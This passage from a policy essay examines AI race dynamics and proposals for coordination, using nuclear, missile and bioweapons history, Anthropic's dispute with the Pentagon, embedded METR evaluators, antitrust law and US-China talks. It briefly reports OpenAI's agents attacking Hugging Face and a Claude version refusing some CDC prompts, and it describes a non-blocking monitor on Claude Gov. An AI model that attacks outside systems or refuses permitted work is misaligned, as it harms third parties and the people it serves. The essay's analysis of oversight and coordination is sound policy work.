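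Each side's plan required the other to give something up first. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union could bargain with only two things, both unknown to the United States: Soviet scientific progress and Soviet supplies of uranium and thorium. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to disclose both at the start, after which the United States could have walked away with the information and all its bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to disarm early.

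A fairer timetable might not have been enough. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where the Soviet Union was weak. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that both governments could have accepted.

Secrecy also distorted the debate inside the American government. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, controlled most of the information about the bomb and could dismiss critics as uninformed. By early 1946 he had persuaded President Truman that the American monopoly would last a long time. Officials who expected a long monopoly had less reason to give it up in negotiations. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard thought the Soviet Union could get good uranium ore and build a bomb fairly quickly, but secrecy rules stifled their objections. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

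Even military planners didn't know how many atomic bombs the United States had. A plan from January 1946 called for 196 bombs, including reserves, to attack 17 Soviet cities, but the country had about seven at the end of that year.

Still, secrecy probably didn't decide the outcome. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks had several reasons to fail, each enough on its own, and that better-informed officials would probably not have saved them. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and American officials wanted theirs as a defence against the larger Soviet army. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also relied on a method for making reactor fuel useless in weapons, and that method turned out not to work, so a signed agreement might have broken down anyway. This is a single case, and historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

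The comparison with AI is not exact either. States controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, while private companies lead the development of AI and sell it worldwide. Zaidi and Dafoe also think nuclear programmes are easier to verify than AI programmes. If two governments couldn't agree on inspecting mines and factories, they may find it at least as hard to agree on inspecting computing centres that also serve ordinary businesses.

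### The missile gap

Groves underestimated a hidden Soviet programme, but a decade later American officials overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. In December 1957, after Sputnik, US intelligence thought the Soviet Union might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. In June 1961 it put the number of launchers at 50 to 100, and the Air Force argued for a higher figure. By September, with better satellite photographs, the estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25, though the Soviet Union actually had four missiles.

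Secrecy in both governments prolonged the mistaken belief in a "missile gap", a Soviet lead over the United States in missiles. Khrushchev boasted about his missiles while hiding how few he had. President Eisenhower had secret photographs from U-2 spy planes that cast doubt on the gap, but he did not publish them, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960.

Secrecy also made a common limit on missiles harder to reach. Inspectors would have exposed Khrushchev's bluff, so he had good reason to keep them out. Once both countries had satellites that could count launchers, they could check a limit without letting anyone in, and in 1972 they agreed on one. States can't check a limit on AI the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities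 are imprecise, so two states could disagree about who is ahead even if neither hid anything.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Several researchers doubt that "arms race" accurately describes AI competition, and think the phrase does harm. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) argues that talk of a race can make rivals more suspicious and less willing to cooperate, even if nobody is racing yet. Governments and developers that believe the talk may then hurry, which makes it seem true.

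Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, objected to the term "arms race" on different grounds. It usually means that rivals are building up their forces faster than normal, and he did not think military spending on AI fitted that description. But he worried that armed forces would cut testing for fear of falling behind, a "race to the bottom" on safety that can happen without a full arms race.

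The missile gap shows how this could happen, because part of the American missile build-up was a response to an arsenal that did not exist. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new "arms races"* (Belfield and Ruhl 2022) draws a similar lesson. But history gives no reason to assume that alarming estimates are always wrong. The Soviet Union was a real rival and later built a very large arsenal, and Groves's mistake shows that a government can also be too relaxed about a hidden competitor.

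Those who say the race is real can now cite documents. Anthropic gave its competitors' behaviour as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose a race, quote this recommendation and President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins.

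These documents are good evidence of rivalry between companies and of what some American officials want, but much weaker evidence of Chinese intentions. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the race between states to build it could be largely imagined, as the missile gap was. But they are judging a government that keeps its military plans secret, as American analysts were when they assessed the Soviet Union in 1957.

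### A treaty without inspectors

Unlike the Baruch Plan, the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. It opened for signature in 1972 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business.

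In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident but had no right to inspect the site. Western governments learned much more about the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

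An accident and a defector thus exposed the Soviet programme, which the convention had failed to do. The lack of inspections also made it hard for states that complied to prove it. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed in a secret American programme until he toured US sites in 1991. Believing that the other side is cheating makes it easier to justify cheating. Inspections might have weakened that belief, although nobody can say whether they would have stopped the Soviet programme.

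A common standard for military AI could likewise restrain only the rivals who meant to follow it, while giving the others cover. Biopreparat's civilian work made its weapons work harder to spot. A military AI project could be similarly hard to tell from a commercial one, because both could use the same chips and much of the same software.

### Frontier models on classified networks

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes Anthropic as the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks. In July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI won agreements with the same maximum value at about that time.

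Most of what the public knows about how the department uses Claude came out because Anthropic sued the department. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a version made for national security work. Its terms were looser than the commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

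Anthropic could not enforce those limits. Once the department had Claude Gov, the company could not change the model, shut it down or see what officials typed into it. A monitor gave each request a risk score, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The company would probably not have known if someone had broken the terms.

The department and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before officials can use it. They give it prompts that imitate real work, then compare its behaviour with that of other models and with human answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, though it responds to the department's feedback. The department that buys and uses the model therefore also decides whether it is good enough. No outside body publishes the results, so a standards committee can't learn from any failures.

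### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was negotiating with Anthropic over wider use of Claude and told the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered officials to put a similar clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

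Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very serious. He also argued that the lawmakers who wrote existing surveillance law had not foreseen what AI makes possible. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he described as illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

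The two sides therefore disagreed less about the uses than about who should decide them. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its limits. A government has good reason not to want to make such calls during an operation. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

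On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either name it a supply chain risk or consider using the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He also said the department had many other vendors and that none had ever raised these concerns. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation as a supply chain risk followed on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote that they were "very close here".

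OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. It published part of the contract, which permits use for all lawful purposes but says that OpenAI's system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit is weaker than Anthropic's, because the department's own directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the department can rewrite the directive. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor. Some employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, took Anthropic's side in a court brief.

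Hegseth's remark about other vendors shows how competition weakened Anthropic's position. A supplier that is alone in insisting on a limit can lose the contract to one that doesn't. If all the suppliers had insisted on the same two limits, the department could not have avoided those limits by changing supplier. But it's debatable whether a few companies should decide together what an elected government may lawfully do. Congress could settle the matter by writing the limits into law, so that every supplier worked under the same rules.

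### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had used two laws. The table draws on the California order, the National Law Review's summary and ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
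| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism | The department had "ample support" for fearing that Anthropic would restrict Claude |

The California judge, Rita Lin, wrote that the department could choose its suppliers but could not retaliate against a critic. She noted that officials had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a threat. They had also kept discussing the use of Mythos, the company's newer model.

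In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that its motive doesn't matter under this law. Anthropic had acknowledged building restrictions into Claude. The department could also cite a 2025 incident in which a commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. But according to the California court, the two limits in dispute existed only in the contract, so Katsas's argument applies better to Claude's training than to the disagreement that led to the designation.

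Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The September ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors using it in their work for the department, but it doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit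 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

Seventeen former national security officials, from administrations of both parties, have backed Anthropic's request and urged the court to reconsider its ruling. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that no company can keep its safety commitments "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". Nobody has yet shown that another developer weakened a safeguard because of the ruling. But a company that sells to the department now has a reason to consult the department before training a model to refuse military tasks. That would make it harder for suppliers to adopt a common standard that the department opposed.

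### What open sources show about China

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), post some of their unclassified purchases online. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected 2,857 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024 for *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). It found that the PLA buys from many private firms and universities as well as the large state-owned arms makers.

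Some records name commercial models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that it had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioning DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had also shown a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's technology. A year earlier, Reuters had described a paper in which Chinese scientists, some from a PLA academy, adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use at the time.

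These sources show that the PLA is interested in commercial models and that researchers linked to it have experimented with them, but not that Chinese forces rely on such models in the field. A tender is only a request, and the supplier may never deliver. Even a contract award doesn't show that the product works, and a supplier may mention DeepSeek simply to look up to date. Secret purchases don't appear in the public records, so outsiders probably know least about the most sensitive systems. The number of notices could also rise because the PLA is publishing more of its purchases, even if it isn't buying more.

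The records are even weaker evidence about the companies' intentions. Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek's and Meta's open models, so a military laboratory can use them without telling the developer. Public sources also don't show who tests these models for the PLA or what failures would stop it from using one.

### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some information secret. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an account of how it had built the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, supported the release because he wanted to justify the project's cost and mark out which information the government could make public. He believed that the report would be of little use to the Soviet Union, but the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies, and it helped the Soviet project.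 The first edition mentioned an unexpected problem in American reactors. Groves removed this from the next edition, and Soviet readers noticed the deletion when they compared the two.

An enemy could use a detailed test report on a military AI model in a similar way. Secrecy can also help negotiations, because leaders can privately explore concessions that the public would punish them for considering. Zaidi and Dafoe give the example of President Nixon's approach to China.

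Other secrets mainly protect officials from argument. Groves used secret information to win debates about how long the American atomic monopoly would last. A later report for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, suggested that it could be dangerous to impress the horrors of atomic war on the American public. In 2026 the Pentagon did not show Anthropic the documents behind its designation of the company until Anthropic had sued. The main memorandum was four pages long, and the government later backed away from its central claim, that Anthropic might still be able to access Claude after delivering it.

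One way to separate the two kinds of secret is to ask what an enemy would gain from learning them. An enemy would gain a lot from a list of a model's weaknesses, but very little from knowing whether an independent team had tested the model, for how long, and who had approved its use. Most contract terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons also seem safe to publish, and OpenAI has released some of its own. Error rates are harder to classify because they would help both an enemy and anyone judging whether a weapon is safe.

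For now, outsiders can't tell which models run on which classified networks, how often they fail, or whether officials respect the limits in the contracts. They also can't tell whether the Pentagon's tests are stricter or weaker than the companies' own. The secret tests could be excellent, but neither a rival government nor a committee trying to write a common standard can know that.

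## Proposals for coordination among companies

Companies can usually share more with one another than armed forces can, because they are free to disclose most of their secrets. Whether a company gains by sharing depends on how its rivals respond. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. The prisoner's dilemma described earlier helps to explain these conditions. In it, two careful developers each get a payoff of 3, and two careless ones each get 2. If only one developer is careful, it gets 0 and its careless rival gets 4.

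| Condition | Effect on the example | Proposals that could bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| Each company trusts the other more | Raises *p*, the probability that the rival is careful | Incident sharing, embedded evaluators, audits |
| Joint care is worth more | Raises the 3 | Joint safety research |
| Being careful alone costs less | Raises the 0 | Windfall clause, promise to assist a leading rival |
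| Cheating a careful rival pays less | Lowers the 4 | Windfall clause, penalties |
| Joint carelessness is worse | Lowers the 2 | Liability, better evidence of the danger |

Trust alone can't solve a prisoner's dilemma, so a proposal that only raises trust needs to be paired with another, unless the companies are already in a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues add that both trust and distrust tend to spread between companies. They favour opening up in small steps, so that neither side can gain much by cheating at any one step.

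### Sharing warnings and incidents

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

Warnings about attackers are the easiest to share, since a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may well work on another's. A company has much less reason to tell its rivals that an unreleased model can do a month of research by itself. The rivals would want to know about the danger, but the news could also make them speed up their own development.

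Askell and colleagues also recommend joint safety research, shared datasets and agreed benchmarks. Such projects would produce useful results and show each company what the others were working on. In 2019 they found little collaboration of this kind, partly because companies struggle to separate research ideas and code from their product plans.

Incidents are harder to share because a company that reports one exposes its own mistakes. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, METR published an investigation that every rival could read. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) urged all frontier companies to act as if the incident had happened to them, and acknowledged less severe incidents at Anthropic. But the attack had an outside victim, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. Companies might be less willing to disclose an incident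 that nobody outside had noticed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's essay, published on 12 September 2026, proposes three steps. First, every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from their governments. Third, those governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did.

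Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had let in six researchers from METR. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the researchers received company computers, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Employees may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. METR keeps the team apart from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects.

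METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic may demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. METR had much less access when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material available to the reviewers from their previous review: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

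Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would also adopt embedded evaluators. In mid-October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* still described this as a promise. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research run a pilot review of its internal system, but public reports up to late November don't show a permanent team at OpenAI like Anthropic's.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the company. He points out that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice behind them, while the six people in Anthropic's arrangement will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He still prefers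 the arrangement to nothing and calls it a pilot, which seems fair. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, also quoted in the article, hopes it becomes standard.

A separate METR study gives some idea of what outsiders can learn about how fast a company is advancing its AI. Between mid-August and late October, METR analysed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports the main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR doesn't accept payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

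Anthropic redacted much of the study. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster.

An agreed pace would be hard to police. METR's own team disagreed somewhat about its estimate, and readers could not check it. A measurement this rough might expose a company going at twice the agreed pace, but probably not one going 20 per cent too fast.

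Evaluators mainly increase trust. Those at Anthropic help OpenAI trust Anthropic, but they tell Anthropic nothing about OpenAI. For companies to trust each other, each would need a team of evaluators with similar access, and the teams would have to measure progress in the same way.

### Agreeing on speed

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI companies to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

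The 2026 Pacing the Frontier letter instead asks the American government to back international work on the tools that pacing would require, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. More than 1,300 computer scientists had signed it by late September. Tools that let companies check one another's speed could give them the confidence they lacked in 2023, but they would still have to agree on a limit.

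Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can study so much in current models. Like Gan's model, his argument depends on safety research making progress during the delay.

Altman said he agreed on the need to pace frontier development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold back the release of new capabilities, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes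 Three-Step Plan*.

Musk's version would protect the public from some dangerous products, but it could make an agreement on speed harder to keep. If companies continued their research but delayed releases, their progress would stay hidden for longer, and they would have more to gain from cheating in secret.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. The pauses of 2026 show that companies can act alone, but they were mostly short and followed faults in the companies' own systems. A company that slows down for years because of a danger to everybody suffers all the disadvantages of the delay and gets only part of the benefit.

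Amodei also thinks that competition can encourage safety. In his follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says that those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it. The only evidence is one chief executive's account of his own company, but if it is accurate, a company that takes precautions alone is at less of a disadvantage than in the simple models, because the precautions help it hire.

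He concedes that this strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic's strategy encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety work. The blogger argues that this is a bad trade-off because even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

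In the follow-up essay, Amodei proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on speed to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors without people), and pacing of frontier AI development more generally. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his earlier argument that companies should set standards together in the meantime, because laws take time to pass.

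Critics cited in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a common limit on speed would help the leaders keep their lead, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive argued for such a limit. Some AI bills try to spare small developers by applying only to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more, but startups dispute that such thresholds free them from extra compliance work, according to Lawfare. A limit that applied only above a high level of capability would not affect most startups, but it could still stop one from overtaking the leaders.

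Developers outside the agreement could also catch up while its members held back. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks other companies will struggle to catch Anthropic and OpenAI. If he is right, those two could slow progress at the frontier for a while without anyone else's consent, but they would lose more of their lead the longer they did so.

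Open-weight models make coordination harder. Anyone can download one, remove its safeguards and build on it, and its developer can't recall it. Releasing such models also doesn't end the contest to be first, as it would in Gan's ideal case, where every company publishes its findings at once. Members of an agreement would probably insist on a right to speed up if an outsider came close, as some safety frameworks already allow a company to relax its safeguards when a rival is careless.

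### What competition law allows

Antitrust law protects competition by making some kinds of cooperation between companies difficult. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war. The companies would all earn more if they kept prices high, but customers benefit because the companies can't agree to do so. An agreement to slow down AI development would also restrict competition, but it could protect people from harm.

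In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under a "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms to it. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering the companies' reasons. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output.

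The risk depends on how companies design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a company whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it. Other companies then pause work on similar models until researchers have dealt with the danger. His analysis of different versions leads to these results:

| Arrangement | Position under US antitrust law |
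|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Each company contracts separately with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back the others |
| The companies sign a pausing agreement | Significant risk that a court condemns it outright |
| A statute requires companies to stop at a given capability | The problem largely disappears, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

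Verification and penalties make companies more likely to keep an agreement, but they also help prove in court that it exists. Even under the rule of reason, safety may not be an acceptable defence. When an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards agreements that address catastrophic AI risks, which fall largely on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

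EU law similarly bans agreements that restrict competition, including agreements to limit technical development, under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on technology that cleans diesel exhaust better than the law required.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union exempts some agreements that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. Companies that agreed to slow AI development would also have to show that the restriction was indispensable and left enough competition. They might find it hard to argue that the agreement promoted technical progress, since it would be designed to slow that progress.

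Most other safety cooperation is probably lawful if it doesn't involve prices, customers or release plans. Gan cites US Justice Department guidance that applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and to the development of standards. Members of the Frontier Model Forum therefore face far less legal risk in warning each other about a security flaw than in agreeing when to launch their next models.

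In 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission held a joint public inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. Several respondents asked for protection for safety work. Guidance could reassure companies, but it wouldn't bind state attorneys general, who can bring their own cases. In September Amodei still said some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and needed government support. His later proposal for a statutory limit on speed would avoid most of the legal problem.

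### Sharing the prize

Companies could also reduce the pressure to race by making it less profitable to win. Under a windfall clause, each company promises to donate much of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to Armstrong and colleagues' race model.

The result depends on how much the companies value the causes. Take the earlier case of two companies that know each other's capability, with μ = 2 and full enmity, and suppose that each values money given to the chosen causes at 60 per cent of money it keeps. Bova and colleagues' formulas then give these figures:

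| | No clause | Winner donates half | Winner donates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a safe win to the winner | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Value of a safe win to the loser | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Chance of disaster | 42% | 28% | 0% |
| Expected value to each company | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

If the winner donates half, it gets 0.5 from what it keeps and 0.3 from the donation, while the loser also gets 0.3 from the donation. The gap between winning and losing falls by half, so both companies take more care. They also expect to do better than without the clause, because the lower risk of disaster outweighs the money given away. If they placed no value on the causes, the clause would not reduce the risk.

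Bova and colleagues find that companies gain more from joining when the race is more dangerous, and that companies that signed early would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead. These results support the proposal, but they rely on the assumption that no company can earn a windfall without risking disaster. If a company expected to become enormously rich from ordinary products, it and its shareholders would see the pledge only as a cost.

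Companies that don't sign the clause would benefit from the lower risk without giving anything up. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs. This protects companies from being the only ones to commit, but it lets a single holdout block the clause. A company rich enough to owe money under the clause might also be powerful enough to resist a court order to pay.

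OpenAI's 2018 Charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI would then leave the race when it was most dangerous, and the leader would have less reason to cut back on safety to stay ahead. The commitment also means that OpenAI would lose less by being careful and falling behind.

OpenAI has promised to stop competing with a rival and help it instead if that rival is careful enough and close enough to success. But OpenAI decides whether a rival meets those conditions. Companies that have spent years trying to outdo each other are unlikely to agree about either condition, and investors who paid for a chance of winning would have reason to object to helping a rival. The promise would be more valuable if rivals made it too, because whichever company fell behind would then help the other.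 However, antitrust authorities might treat an agreement about when to stop competing as unlawful.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five of the companies develop frontier models, and Nvidia supplies much of the industry with chips. Gan describes four layers of control that each company agreed to put in place:

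1. Internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. These could become a common standard, since all five developers would help write them. But the agreement contains no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI, and Gan's model suggests it would not slow the race.

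The Accord also does little to build trust between companies. It doesn't require them to publish audit results, so a company may never learn whether its rivals passed. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic provide more information, because METR can publish what it finds. They arrived in October, which fits the Accord's third layer, but Amodei had promised them more than two weeks before the signing, so little of the credit belongs to the Accord.

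Gan notes that the regular meetings have already raised antitrust questions. The companies should face fairly low legal risk if they discuss how to test a model for dangerous knowledge of chemistry. Discussing when to release the model would be much riskier, even though an agreement on timing might do more to ease the race.

The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. A law could impose penalties and bind American developers that never signed. But if the law contained only the four layers, each company would still choose its own speed.

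## Proposals for coordination between states, and how compliance could be checked

The White House Accord covers only American companies, so a law based on it would not apply to a Chinese developer. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments began to discuss AI directly, but by early December they had agreed on very little that either could check.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

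Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start new talks on AI safety. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could reveal little for that reason, much as the Soviet Union distrusted inspections in 1946.

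China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. At their Washington summit a few days later, the two presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

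*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes nearly matching accounts from the two governments. The White House fact sheet and the Chinese State Council's text both promise an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text keeps the usual term. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the fact sheet doesn't define an incident. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

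In November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who leads the American side in AI safety talks with China, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). That would be useful, since even friendly governments' AI institutes have struggled to get comparable results from the same model, but it need not commit either country to using the methods they exchange.

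In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a column for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) suggests that the US-China talks on AI should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. One advantage of a rule about releases is that the other government can often obtain a public model and run its own tests. It would learn much less about models that a company uses only internally or supplies to an army.

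Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no "major military operation" should start without a person involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, in which Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

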